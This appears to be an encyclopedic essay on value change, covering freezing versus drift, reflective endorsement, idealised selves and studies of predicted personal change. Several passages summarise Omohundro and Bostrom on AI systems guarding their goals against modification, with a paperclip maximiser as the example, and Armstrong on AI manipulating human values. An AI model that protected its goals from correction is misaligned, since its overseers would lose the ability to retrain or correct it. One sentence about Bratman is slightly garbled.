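# Reflective endorsement as a standard for value change, and safeguards against values an agent would reject

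## Why might an agent want its values neither frozen nor free to drift?

Value change is a change in what an agent cares about for its own sake. Here, an agent is anything that chooses between actions based on what it cares about. That nearly always means a person, though several writers on the subject have artificial agents in mind. In a familiar case, a woman who has put her work before everything has a daughter, and within a year she cares more about the child's welfare than about her work. In another, a priest loses his faith, and over the next few years he also stops caring about obedience and humility, which he had valued for their own sake.

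An agent that sees such a change coming can try to freeze its values, which means preventing all further change. It can let them drift, which means letting them change without anyone directing or checking the process. Or it can allow change within limits and keep a way back in case the change goes wrong. The usual standard for this third option is reflective endorsement, which is approval of a value or a change in values that survives the agent's own critical examination. The earlier self and the later self are the same agent before and after a change of values, each judging by the values it has at the time. A safeguard is an arrangement made in advance to limit or respond to a change of values without forbidding all change.

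### What counts as a change of values

People often change what they want without changing their values. Someone choosing between two lottery tickets doesn't care which she gets until she learns that the one on the left has won. She then wants that ticket, but only because she already wanted money. A commuter who switches from the bus to the train has changed only his means of getting to work. Temptation is a different case, because the person acts against a value he still holds. A man who has sworn off drink but accepts a whisky at a wedding still values sobriety, and he may well regret the whisky while he is drinking it.

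In practice, these distinctions can be hard to draw. The new mother has learned a great deal, including the point of the conversations about schools that once seemed dull, so part of her new attitude comes from learning. A reasonable test is whether her old values, together with what she now knows, would justify the place her daughter has taken in her life. If so, she has found a better way to something she already wanted; otherwise, her values have changed. Information can also change someone's values without justifying the change. News of a death may leave a sociable man with no desire for company, even though it gives him no reason to avoid it.

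### The argument for freezing

The case for freezing is short, and it assumes surprisingly little:

1. An agent deciding now ranks possible futures by the values it has now. It has no others to rank them by.
2. What happens later depends partly on what the later self does, and the later self will act on the values it then has.
3. A later self with the present values will pick whatever the present values rank highest. A later self with other values will pick by another ranking.
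4. So, by the present ranking, a future in the hands of a changed self is at best as good as a future in the hands of an unchanged one, and usually worse.
5. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change.

The fourth step compares what the later self would choose under the present values, *V*, and under the altered values, *W*, assuming it faces the same options either way. The unchanged self picks the option *a* that scores highest on *V*, and the changed self picks the option *b* that scores highest on *W*. No option scores higher than *a* on *V*, so *V(a)* ≥ *V(b)*, with equality only when *b* is just as good as *a* by the present values.

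In the stock illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would probably kill if he wanted to. The later Gandhi would be perfectly satisfied with his new outlook, but that counts only as far as the present Gandhi cares about it, and the present Gandhi cares a good deal more about the victims. To have this reason to refuse, he only has to want something and notice that getting it depends partly on what his later self does. He needn't believe that his values are true, or that he would cease to exist if he lost them.

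In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) applied this reasoning to artificial agents. He argued that a self-improving system will tend to represent its goals as a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how much the system wants it. He also argued that almost all such systems will then protect that function from modification. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible predicts that it would make fewer with a different goal, so it guards the goal it has. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to rewrite their own utility functions.

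*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) includes the preservation of final goals, here called values, in a wider thesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. The preservation claim covers only final goals, since an agent has good reason to revise its subgoals when it learns something. Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent serves its final goals best by changing them, and these show where the short proof above can fail.

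Some cases break the assumption that an agent has the same options whatever its values. Other people may be able to read an agent's goals and treat it accordingly, so a merchant who sincerely cares about honesty may get credit that a merely calculating one does not. They may also have preferences about what the agent values, and reward or punish it for that. Or a rarely used part of the agent's goals may take more resources to store and process than it is ever worth. In each case, the agent trades away part of *V* because the trade is better by *V*'s own standards.

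An agent's final goals may also include being moved by certain values, such as compassion. *V* then ranks the agent's own motives as well as events in the outside world, and a change of motive can score higher on *V* than staying the same. For example, a selfish man who sincerely wishes he cared about other people has a reason to take a pill that would make him care. His wish is a meta-value, a value about which values to have or how they may change. People have many meta-values. Many would object to a change in their values brought about by hypnosis but welcome the same change if it came from reading and argument.

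This exception weakens the case for freezing values more than its place in a list of exceptions suggests. The five steps establish that an agent will resist changes that its present values condemn, all things considered. Whether that amounts to freezing depends on what those values are. A paperclip maximiser with no view about its own motives would keep its values frozen. A person who wants to become kinder, or to keep learning what is worth wanting, would by the same reasoning welcome some changes and resist others.

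Even when an agent's meta-values favor a change, it still expects some loss from changing. Let *m* be the value the agent currently places on the change itself. The agent should accept the change when *m* exceeds *V(a)* − *V(b)*, the loss it expects from having a differently motivated self in charge. That loss grows with the agent's power. An ordinary person's later values will mostly affect their own life and a few others, so they can accept a fair amount of change. A ruler whose decisions bind millions has much more to lose, as would a machine with similar reach.

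### What an agent loses by freezing

People can freeze their values only if those values are definite enough to preserve, and most people's aren't. Someone who values fairness may have no settled view on whether it means equal shares or shares according to need. Someone else may be unsure how much animal suffering matters. If either of them froze their values today, it is not obvious what they would be preserving. The inequality between *V(a)* and *V(b)* requires a ranking of every option the later self will face, and human values leave some of those options unranked.

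An agent's current values may also be mistaken. Hardly anyone would thank a parent for fixing their values at age six, and few would be happy with the values they had at eighteen. Someone who sees errors in their past values has some evidence that their present values contain errors too, and freezing those values would remove the means of finding the errors.

A defender of freezing could reply that an agent who would welcome correction cares most about getting things right, so she can freeze that meta-value and let her ordinary values change. This position is fairly popular, but its defenders have conceded most of the point, since nearly everything she would recognise as a value is now open to revision. The original worry also applies to meta-values, because they are values about values. A person picked up her view of what counts as a good reason to change her mind somewhere, and she can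 be wrong about it.

Nora Ammann, a researcher who works on the philosophy of AI, makes a further argument, from open-endedness. People have limited minds and are not born knowing everything the world might contain. Sooner or later they meet situations they have never conceived of and have no evaluative attitude towards. They must form such an attitude in order to act, so an agent with these limits cannot function without its values changing at least sometimes.

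Ammann's idea of value change includes more than giving up one value for another. A person can also add a value, as when someone who has always prized courage comes to prize compassion too, or refine one, as when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. For Ammann, a genuine change is one that could have gone another way. For example, a child's horror at all violence could lead her to become a pacifist. It could equally lead her to conclude that only a state with a monopoly of force can keep violence down, and to become a firm believer in the police.

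One reply is that the adult's values were latent in the child and growing up brings them out. For that to cover every case, though, the child's mind would already have to contain an attitude to everything the adult will ever have an attitude to, which is implausible. Another reply is that the values that change are superficial and something constant lies underneath. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued this about tastes in general in 1977. For instance, they explained heroin addiction by an unchanging demand for a commodity they named euphoria, which becomes harder to produce the more of it a person has consumed. Ammann objects that one can always invent a deeper value that makes the surface changes look like mere changes of means, and that a method that can accommodate any observation explains nothing.

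She is right that the method is too easy, but that doesn't make every story of this kind false. A man who takes up poetry may really have been after pleasure the whole time. The more important limit is that open-endedness shows only that values have to grow to cover new situations, not that an agent must ever give up a value it already holds. A determined conservative could accept the whole argument and still insist on the smallest extension that each new situation requires. But he can't refuse all change and still act sensibly when he keeps meeting situations he didn't expect.

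### The case for letting values drift

In a forum essay, Gordon Worley takes roughly the view that if values must change anyway, we can stop worrying about it. He was writing partly about effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and who sometimes fear that their altruism will fade as they get older. He reasons that they came to value altruism because of conditions in their lives, and advises them to let it fade if those conditions change.

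The advice rests on Worley's view that people go wrong by treating values as possessions they can keep or lose. He describes valuing instead as a long series of acts in which the brain registers some pattern of action as good, and that signal strengthens the habit. "My values" is a summary that a person draws up afterwards. Such habits naturally respond to circumstances, and he sees drift as on the whole a good sign, since it reflects new evidence and more time to think. The best explanation he can find for resisting it is attachment to present values and fear of impermanence.

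He adds an argument from symmetry that is harder to dismiss. Most altruists would be disturbed to discover racists setting up incentives to keep one another racist despite contrary evidence. They should then be uneasy about doing the same for altruism, since such incentives work equally well for preserving good and bad values.

The essay drew sharp replies. One critic pointed out that if a value weren't worth keeping because its causes could have been different, no value would be worth keeping, since this is true of every value anyone has ever held. A person also has to use values to decide which values to keep. Someone who cares about preventing suffering can agree that evolution might have gone differently and still care about preventing it.

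Worley answered that he was only describing how minds work, not saying what anyone should do. That is hard to reconcile with advice to let altruists drift.

Other critics thought that Worley had confused two kinds of value change. A person persuaded by a good argument may be moving closer to what she would value with more information and more time. If a stray cosmic ray alters her brain, or somebody manipulates her, she has no such reason to trust the result. People who worry about drift mostly have the second kind in mind, while Worley's cheerful description fits the first. He replied that these better-informed values are themselves a construction with no clear counterpart in the world. He may be right, but persuasion differs from brain damage whether or not anyone has identified those values. A third criticism was that a person's efforts to steer her values are among the causes that shape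 them, so the fact that values have causes is no reason to stop steering.

Only the symmetry argument survives from the case, and it counts against locking in values without examining them rather than in favour of drift. Drift may rid a racist of his prejudice, but it may just as well make a decent man racist, and nobody will notice which has happened because nobody is checking. Most possible changes to a set of values are not improvements, for much the same reason that most random changes to a recipe aren't.

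### How well people foresee their own changes

All of this assumes that an agent can foresee changes in its values. The best-known evidence on whether people can is in *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). The paper reports six studies with more than 19,000 participants, most of whom were recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated how important ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism, were to them. Some then repeated the ratings as they would have answered ten years earlier, and others as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers compared predictions with reports for the same decade of life. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30.

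At every age the researchers could analyse, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. The regression coefficient for the gap was −0.46 for values, compared with −0.14 for personality and −0.19 for preferences such as favourite food and best friend. The gap in values shrank with age but was still −0.34 among people over 50. In a smaller study of 170 people, some participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of $80 for a concert the following week by the band that had been their favourite ten years before.

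The obvious weakness of the study by Quoidbach and colleagues is that it relied on what people remembered of their past selves. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the researchers should have measured change directly. They had a partial defence for personality. In a separate American survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, roughly nine years apart, the correlation between the two tests was 0.52. In their own sample, the correlation between present and remembered personality was 0.51, and between present and predicted personality 0.65. A higher correlation means less change, so the memories looked about right and the predictions too stable. The researchers had no such check for values.

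The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a subtler objection, which the journalist David Berreby passed on. Someone can be sure that she will change without knowing how. If each of five tastes has a 30 per cent chance of changing, the best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, yet the chance that at least one will change is 83 per cent. The same problem affects ratings of values. Suppose a man thinks that tradition is as likely to become two points more important to him as two points less. His best single guess is his present rating, which the researchers would score as a prediction of no change, though he fully expects to move by two points. A perfectly rational forecaster could therefore show the "illusion". When the researchers simply asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person and how much they would, the gap was still there. But that question is about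 the whole person, so the result isn't much evidence about values in particular.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, ran the kind of study the critics had asked for, following 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating seniors for four months. Participants rated their values and personality at the start and predicted their later ratings. At the end they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers. Averaged over all the measures, people underestimated their future change by 0.72 of a standard deviation. They also underestimated their past change, by 0.51, so they did not remember changing more than they had.

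Ellenberg's point still applies to the first of those figures, and so does ordinary noise, because people rarely answer the same questionnaire identically twice. Neither easily explains Molouki and colleagues' other finding, about the direction of change. On most measures, about as many people went down as up, so the average change was close to zero, but the predicted change was clearly positive. Those who went down had mostly not predicted it, and they made larger errors than those who went up, for values as well as for personality. In the first study's personality scores, people who fell by 12 points on a 100-point scale had predicted a rise of almost 4. For values, going down meant caring less about something than before, which a separate group of raters considered undesirable for nine values out of ten.

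Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, found something similar when they asked 934 people in four studies to rate their values in the past, present and future. Participants expected their values to keep changing. In the first study, 124 British students expected to care more in future about helping others and also more about wealth and power, though these two kinds of values usually move in opposite directions when values actually change. People could imagine gaining values much more easily than they could imagine which values the new ones would displace.

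Researchers dispute how common the underestimate is, and their most detailed argument concerns life satisfaction, which isn't a value. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed a long-running American survey and found that people's satisfaction changed more than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, found the same pattern in the averages, with a predicted change of 0.82 points and an actual change of 0.97 on an eleven-point scale. But only 36 per cent of individuals had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much.

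The effect seems to start in childhood. *Forever young* (2024) reports that children aged 4 to 11 accepted that they had changed but doubted that they would change again. They did not show this asymmetry when asked about other people. A study of 83 children is limited evidence, but if adults show the same pattern, a friend may be a better judge than the person herself of how much her values are likely to change.

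So the evidence that people overlook unwelcome change is stronger than the evidence that they overlook change in general, which is mixed. A young woman who decides to let her values drift will probably imagine the things she will come to care about. She is less likely to imagine the things she will stop caring about, and those are the changes she would want to stop if she could see them coming.

### Slack without wandering off

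Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argued in 2018 that the balance between freezing and drift is about to shift. People can do little to hold their own values in place now, but he expects many to do so once they can fine-tune them. They would do it partly for the same reason as Gandhi and partly in self-defence, because powerful AI systems may become very good at manipulating what people want. A longer lifespan would strengthen the motive, because values that drift randomly for centuries may end up almost anywhere, including at a set of values that its holder approves of and so never changes again.

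Armstrong sees risks in the ability to fix values. Parents could fix the values of their children. Many pre-adolescents would object to how adolescence will change their values, and some might be allowed to avoid that change and keep the values of a ten-year-old for life. Harmful values could last forever. Humanity might split into factions that know they will never persuade one another of anything, though Armstrong thinks this could also make them more relaxed in each other's company, since nobody would have any reason to preach. He also suspects that much apparent disagreement about values is really disagreement about facts, which would be harder to sustain.

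If he had full control over his own values, he would want some slack and some moral progress, but also a constraint to keep his values from drifting too far from where they started.

Wanting values neither frozen nor free to drift is a preference, not a worked-out proposal, and its two halves are in tension. Some moral progress has required large changes in values. An heir to a slave plantation who kept his values close to where they began would have ruled out the change he most needed to make. A looser limit would have allowed that change, but it would also have allowed a kinder man to change just as much for the worse. The effect of such a limit therefore depends on how one measures distance between values, and from what starting point. Armstrong's rule needs a starting point, and the same person would supply a different one at five, at eighteen and at fifty.

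## What is it to endorse a value on reflection?

Unlike Armstrong's limit on drift, reflective endorsement doesn't seem to require comparing an agent's values with the ones it started with. Suppose the heir to a slave plantation thinks hard about slavery and comes to reject it. His new values meet the standard because he still approves of them after examining them, however far they are from his old ones.

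People approve of many values they have never examined, which makes it hard to explain what examination adds. Some philosophers ask whether the actual person, after stepping back from a value, decides to stand by it. Others ask what an idealised self, a hypothetical version of the person with more information, time or clarity, would approve of. Defenders of actual endorsement tend to move towards the idealised kind because of problems with their own view.

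### Explaining a value and justifying it

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, points out that an explanation of why people hold moral values may not show that they have any reason to keep them. The eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville suggested, perhaps ironically, that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. That might be a decent explanation of why people are honest. But a woman who believes it will ask why she should be honest when honesty requires her to give up something she badly wants. Korsgaard calls this the normative question: what justifies the claims that morality makes on us?

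The woman fears that she would stop valuing honesty if she learned where that value comes from. In the method that Korsgaard calls reflective endorsement, she finds out where it comes from, as far as she can, and sees whether she still has reason to be glad that she values honesty. She is asking whether it is good to be a person who cares about honesty, not whether honesty corresponds to some moral fact.

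Korsgaard finds this method in David Hume, who thought that actions are vicious because we disapprove of them, not the reverse. On that view, we can't check moral feelings against independent moral facts, but we can still ask whether people are better off having them. Hume thought they are, because benevolence is pleasant to feel and makes other people like us, and a satisfied wish for a friend's success is as satisfying as any other. Only someone who cares about the friend for the friend's own sake can have these pleasures, so Hume was arguing that we benefit from having values that aren't about our own interest, not recommending kindness as a means to an end.

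Bernard Williams applied a similar test to whole societies. He compared a society's values to a place where its members live, and proposed asking whether people flourish there. Korsgaard illustrates this with the ideals of masculinity and femininity. People who have given up these ideals complain that the ideals stunted everyone's growth, and they stop judging people by them. They rarely claim to have found that the ideals were false.

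Both versions judge values by a further standard, happiness for Hume and flourishing for Williams. This works well enough when nobody disputes that standard. The priest who lost his faith, and with it his concern for obedience and humility, may now be healthier and less anxious. But his earlier self would have denied that health and calm are what make a life go well. When a change of values also changes what someone counts as flourishing, appealing to flourishing can't settle whether the change was good.

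### Turning a standard on itself

One response is to do without the further standard and apply a way of judging to itself, a test Korsgaard attributes to Hume's earlier work. She uses "faculty" for any power of the mind that produces a certain kind of verdict, as the understanding produces beliefs and the moral sense produces approval and disapproval. A faculty passes the test if it judges its own workings favourably.

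Hume thought that the understanding fails when we use it to judge itself. Suppose a bookkeeper adds up a long column and is 95 per cent confident of the total. She knows that people misjudge their own reliability, so she drops to 92 per cent. But she made that allowance with the same fallible mind, so she ought to allow for error there too, which takes her to 90. Hume believed that each further round would lower her confidence, without end, so the longer she reasoned about whether to trust her reasoning, the less she would trust any of its results.

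Hume thought that people would still endorse their moral sense after reflecting on where it comes from. He traced moral approval to sympathy, the tendency to feel what other people feel. A person who learns this and then considers sympathy itself will approve of it, so knowing the origin of her moral feelings strengthens them.

Neither result is secure. The bookkeeper's 95 per cent could as easily be too low as too high, and if her possible corrections average out to zero, she can go through any number of rounds and remain at 95. The moral sense passes too easily. Hume's predecessor Francis Hutcheson considered a moral sense that approved of malice. Most people would deplore it, but someone who had it would presumably be delighted to learn that it arose from spite. Hume could add that such a person would be hated and miserable, and so would fail the test of self-interest. That is often true,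 but it depends on how other people treat the malicious, and a sufficiently powerful or well-liked villain might avoid that treatment. A person can therefore approve of their own values and still be in a trap, meaning that their earlier self would reject those values on reflection.

### Testing each motive

Korsgaard thinks Hume and Williams stopped too early, because they tested general dispositions but not the particular motives that come from them. She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. Nobody else knows about it. The lawyer would hate herself for destroying the will, but she has read Hume, and she knows she disapproves of injustice because unjust acts generally undermine a useful system. Destroying this will would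 do no harm and some good. So her disapproval looks poorly grounded here, even if it is good to have in general, and she would cure herself of it if she could.

If the lawyer considers doing what is useful instead, she can ask the same question about usefulness. She feels drawn to it, just as she felt drawn to honesty, and being drawn to something isn't yet a reason to do it. For Korsgaard, this is the basic problem of having a reflective mind. An animal acts on its desires, but a person can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it. Korsgaard uses "reason" as a name for "reflective success", meaning that the desire has stood up to scrutiny.

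Each motive therefore has to pass a test, which Korsgaard takes from Kant. The person states the maxim of the proposed action, meaning what she would do and for what purpose, and asks whether she could will it as a law. Korsgaard borrows three maxims from Plato:

- I will keep my weapon, because I want it for myself.
- I will refuse to return your weapon, because I want it for myself.
- I will refuse to return your weapon, because you have gone mad and may hurt someone.

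Keeping your weapon because I want it is bad, but keeping my own weapon because I want it is harmless, and keeping a weapon from a madman is justified. The first maxim has the same purpose as the second and the same act as the third, so it is bad because of how its act and purpose fit together.

So far the test requires only that a motive could serve as a law, and leaves open whom the law covers. Someone could make it her law to follow the desire of the moment, to promote her own interests over her whole life, or to act only on principles that all rational beings could share. Which law she adopts depends on what Korsgaard calls her practical identity, the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Most people have several such identities, such as parent, doctor, Catholic or friend. These identities give a person reasons to act, and she is obligated not to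 do what they forbid. For example, a psychiatrist who values herself as a psychiatrist is obligated not to betray a patient's confidence.

This account of endorsement is more demanding than Hume's, and it better describes what people do when they aren't sure whether to trust a new value. But the test can be only as good as the identity that supplies the law, so the problem becomes whether that identity is a good one.

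### Desires about desires

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt gave another account of stepping back, one that makes no use of laws. People want things, and they also have second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. Frankfurt was mainly interested in second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. A psychotherapist who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but have no wish to take it. He has a second-order desire to feel the craving, but no second-order volition that it move him to act.

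An unwilling addict craves the drug but has a second-order volition not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, he feels moved by something other than himself. A willing addict is glad to have the craving and would want it back if it faded. Frankfurt contrasted both with a "wanton", who follows whichever desire is strongest and has no preference about which one that is. Korsgaard doubts that a person could be a wanton. She argues that someone who always acts on the desire of the moment is treating it as a reason, and has thereby adopted a principle about their own desires.

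On Frankfurt's account, to endorse a value is to want it to govern what you do. By that standard, a selfish man who would take a pill to make himself care about other people already endorses caring about them.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. The addict has a craving and also a wish that it not move him to act. If both are equally part of him, why does the wish express what he really stands for? The wish doesn't gain authority just by being second-order. If its authority comes from a third-order desire, that desire needs support from a fourth-order one, and so on without end.

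Watson suggested distinguishing what people want from what they judge worthwhile. A mother worn out by her child's screaming may have a sudden urge to drown him in the bath, yet see nothing worthwhile in doing it. She disowns the urge because it conflicts with her values, and she doesn't need a desire about her desires to do so. This seems right about the mother, but it is less useful to people wondering whether to keep their values, since it takes their judgements about what is worthwhile as given. For example, a man brought up to think sex shameful may go on judging it shameful for years while wishing he didn't.

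Frankfurt replied in 1987 with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who has done a sum can always check it again, but he can stop without being arbitrary if he is confident that further checks would give the same result. Similarly, a person can commit himself to a desire in the belief that further reflection wouldn't change his mind. In later work Frankfurt explained endorsement in terms of satisfaction. A person endorses a desire when he has a higher-order desire in its favour and no interest in changing that arrangement. Having no interest in change isn't a further desire that would itself need endorsing, so the regress stops.

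This gives the process of revising values a stopping condition. But as Michael Bratman pointed out, people can lack any interest in changing because they are exhausted or depressed. Bratman looked instead to how people make plans and stick to them. Consider a man who often feels vengeful but has a settled policy of giving revenge no weight when he decides how to treat people. For Bratman, he has rejected the desire because he has this policy. The policy counts as his own view because policies of this kind give people's lives continuity over the years, connecting, for example, what he intended last spring with what he does now. It needs no higher policy to support it, so long as it doesn't conflict with his others.

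Bratman's is the best of these answers to Watson, I would have to concede if pressed on ordinary cases, 

but it is weakest where values are changing. A woman halfway through losing her faith has old policies that tie her to her past and new ones that tie her to the life she is starting to lead. Each set does hold a life together, and they are different lives.

### The Mafioso

Korsgaard's 1996 book of lectures includes a comment by G. A. Cohen, who asks readers to imagine a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso sees nothing wrong with hurting people and doesn't value kindness for its own sake. When the code requires him to do something hideous that he would much rather not do, he steels himself the way a conscientious person does, by thinking that he couldn't live with himself if he failed. He has reflected on his practical identity and endorses it, so if obligation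 comes from such endorsement, he is obligated to kill when his code requires it.

Cohen also thought Korsgaard had exaggerated the link between obligation and identity. In a passage that the blogger Downing quotes, he says that he could give nothing to people dying far away, feel bad about it, and still be entirely himself, and that he might even find it typical of him.

Korsgaard agreed that the Mafioso has, in a real sense, an obligation to keep to his code, because he does bind himself by it. But she held that he has a deeper obligation to give the code up. Reflection has a rule of its own, which is not to stop until one reaches an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. The Mafioso has stopped early, and if he went on, he would find that he values his role only because he is a human being who needs some such role to have reasons at all. He would then have to value humanity, in himself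 and in others.

Much then depends on whether reflection really leads there. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, reports a standard difficulty, which is that something can be a condition of all valuing without being valuable in itself. Oxygen, for example, is a condition of all human valuing. Bagnoli notes that Korsgaard has since dropped the inference from being a condition of valuing to being valuable in itself. Korsgaard now claims, more modestly, that whenever we value anything we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves. The Mafioso could accept this, since he already values himself, and it would take a further argument to show that he must also value his victims.

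David Enoch objects more generally to Korsgaard's claim that someone who ignores the demands of reflection fails as an agent. He asks why anyone should mind, since a person might be content to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent that doesn't care about meeting an agent's standards. Bagnoli herself thinks that Korsgaard relies too heavily on the point of view of the person deliberating. Imagining what one could endorse can't replace discussion with other people, who can raise objections one would never have thought of. The Mafioso might reach different conclusions if his victims took part in his reflections.

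Korsgaard's answer also changes whose endorsement counts. The actual Mafioso has reflected and approves of his code, but her answer relies on a hypothetical version of him who has reflected to the end and would give it up.

### What an idealised self would value

Idealising subjectivism makes this hypothetical judge the standard. It holds that something is valuable for an agent if, and because, the agent would value it after some idealisation, such as learning all the relevant facts or thinking with perfect clarity. The "because" separates this view from belief in objective values. Someone who believes in objective values might agree that a perfectly informed person would value the right things, since such a person would see what they were. The idealising subjectivist thinks the idealised self's attitudes make those things valuable, so there are no independent values for it to see.

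Part of the view's appeal is that it explains how people can be wrong about their own values without bringing in any values beyond their own. For example, a man devoted to his puppy would lose interest if he learned that it was an unfeeling robot. A campaigner might drop her cause if she realised that she had taken it up to impress a friend.

Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith gave influential versions of this idea in the 1980s and 1990s. For Railton, a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible, which combines idealisation with Frankfurt's second order. Smith asks what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual circumstances. He treats the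 idealised self as an adviser because simply doing what it would do could go badly for the actual person. A squash player who has just lost badly may be so angry that he would hit his opponent with the racket if he walked over to shake hands. His fully rational self would feel no anger and would shake hands, but would advise him to leave the court. Smith also expected all fully rational people to converge in what they want, so he is less of a subjectivist than the other two.

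### Why idealise at all?

Enoch asks what entitles a subjectivist to idealise. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. In the same way, Enoch argues, improving someone's information makes sense if her desires are evidence of what is valuable, but not if they determine it.

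Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information can also show people what they are choosing between. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the two of them are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet love it on the first bite. In both cases, the person's desires rest on a poor idea of what the option would be like. Sobel compares providing this information to carefully testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure that she isn't tasting toothpaste. They do this only so that she responds to the ice cream itself, and they needn't assume that one flavour is really the best.

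This is a good answer to Enoch, and Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the standard to get particular answers would hardly have chosen one whose verdicts are so hard to discover. But he is writing about the well-being of a person whose tastes are more or less settled, and a change in values alters those tastes. The woman who put her work first can learn what life with a daughter would be like, and that she would love it once she had become a different sort of person, but this information doesn't tell her whether to become that sort of person.

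The ice-cream test also shows why it is hard to be fully informed. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that nobody could compare all the lives open to her from a single point of view. Knowing what it is like to live as a contemplative nun takes a nun's patience and faith, while knowing what it is like to be a nightclub singer takes quite different traits, some of which would make the convent unbearable. If a woman tried one life after the other, her memory of the first would affect how she experienced the second, but if she forgot the first, she couldn't compare them.

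J. David Velleman had raised a different problem in 1988. The same facts can be presented in different forms, and the form affects how people respond. A table of deaths from malaria and a film about one of the children may both be accurate, but a man deciding between a donation and a new piano may well choose differently after each. Telling him to be fully informed doesn't settle whether he should read the table or watch the film, or how often. Asking for the most vivid presentation possible doesn't solve the problem, because vividness can distort as well as inform.

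Rosati and Velleman undermine the belief that idealising a person leads to one fully informed self whose verdict is final, but neither shows that information is useless. Sobel's reason for idealising still applies by degrees, since a person who understands her options better has a better claim to authority than one who understands them worse, even if nobody could understand them completely.

### Carlsmith's objections

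The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written that idealising subjectivism used to be something like his best guess about the nature of value, but that he now doubts it can provide an authoritative standard. He starts by contrasting us with a paperclip maximiser. If the machine's goal were written down somewhere inside it, one could give it any amount of knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. But one could also just read the goal, so there would be no need to idealise the machine to learn what it valued.

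People have a jumble of wants, habits and half-formed judgements rather than a definite list of values, and idealisation has to turn this jumble into something definite. For an idealising subjectivist, a person's values depend on the outcome of the right procedure, and it isn't yet known which procedure is right. So the subjectivist can't reject a procedure on the grounds that it would change the person's values.

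This leads to **indeterminacy**. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's idealised self read it? Beforehand, the change looks more like brainwashing, but afterwards she would consider it an insight. The order in which she reads things may also matter, so two equally well-informed versions of her could end up with opposed values. And a self with all the information would be nothing like her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons no human could follow, and who thinks it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. He can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has gone wrong.

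Letting the person choose the procedure for reflection leads to **circularity**. If she chooses it using her actual attitudes, those attitudes escape the scrutiny that everything else undergoes, and she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about what to value. If she uses her idealised attitudes, she first needs to know how to idealise them, which is like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best one. It also isn't enough for a procedure to win the approval of the self it produces, because effective brainwashing would do that too. Further checks don't help much, because even if ten copies of her thought about each step for a thousand years, she could still wonder whether a hundred copies would have spotted a mistake.

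The least familiar objection, **passivity**, is that someone who treats every choice as an attempt to match what a better self would choose has no way to decide once she is that better self. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have full information. Then you should do whatever you would do in your present position, but that is what you are trying to decide. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to create their values by choosing, and that this is true throughout reflection, not only at the end. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be a monster, Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow it.

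The circularity and passivity objections are strong against using idealisation to define what is valuable. They are weaker against using it to test changes of value, as Carlsmith partly allows. Many useful words have vague boundaries, and different ways of idealising a person may still give many of the same results. None of Carlsmith's own plausible idealised selves, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats. Shared results like this can rule out some changes, even when they can't settle which of the rest to accept.

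In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made a proposal based on such agreement, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". He suggested that a very powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Carlsmith's questions also apply to this proposal, because someone has to decide how to extrapolate and how much agreement is enough.

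Deferring to idealised reflection in the hope that all the procedures converge is also risky. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that a person with firm convictions may give up something she thinks worth fighting for and get the output of a fairly arbitrary procedure instead. The reader concluded that the argument for deferring, that people gain if the procedures converge and lose nothing if they don't, holds only for those whose values are still vague.

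### Choosing which ideal self to trust

A 2022 article in *Synthese* starts from the premise that each person has many ideal selves and discusses which of them she should listen to. Its example is a woman called Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work, but most of all wants to protect the environment. With full information and no errors of reasoning, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist or an investor in green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist who is close friends with her fellow terrorists. Each of these selves develops consistently from her current values, and some would be horrified by the others.

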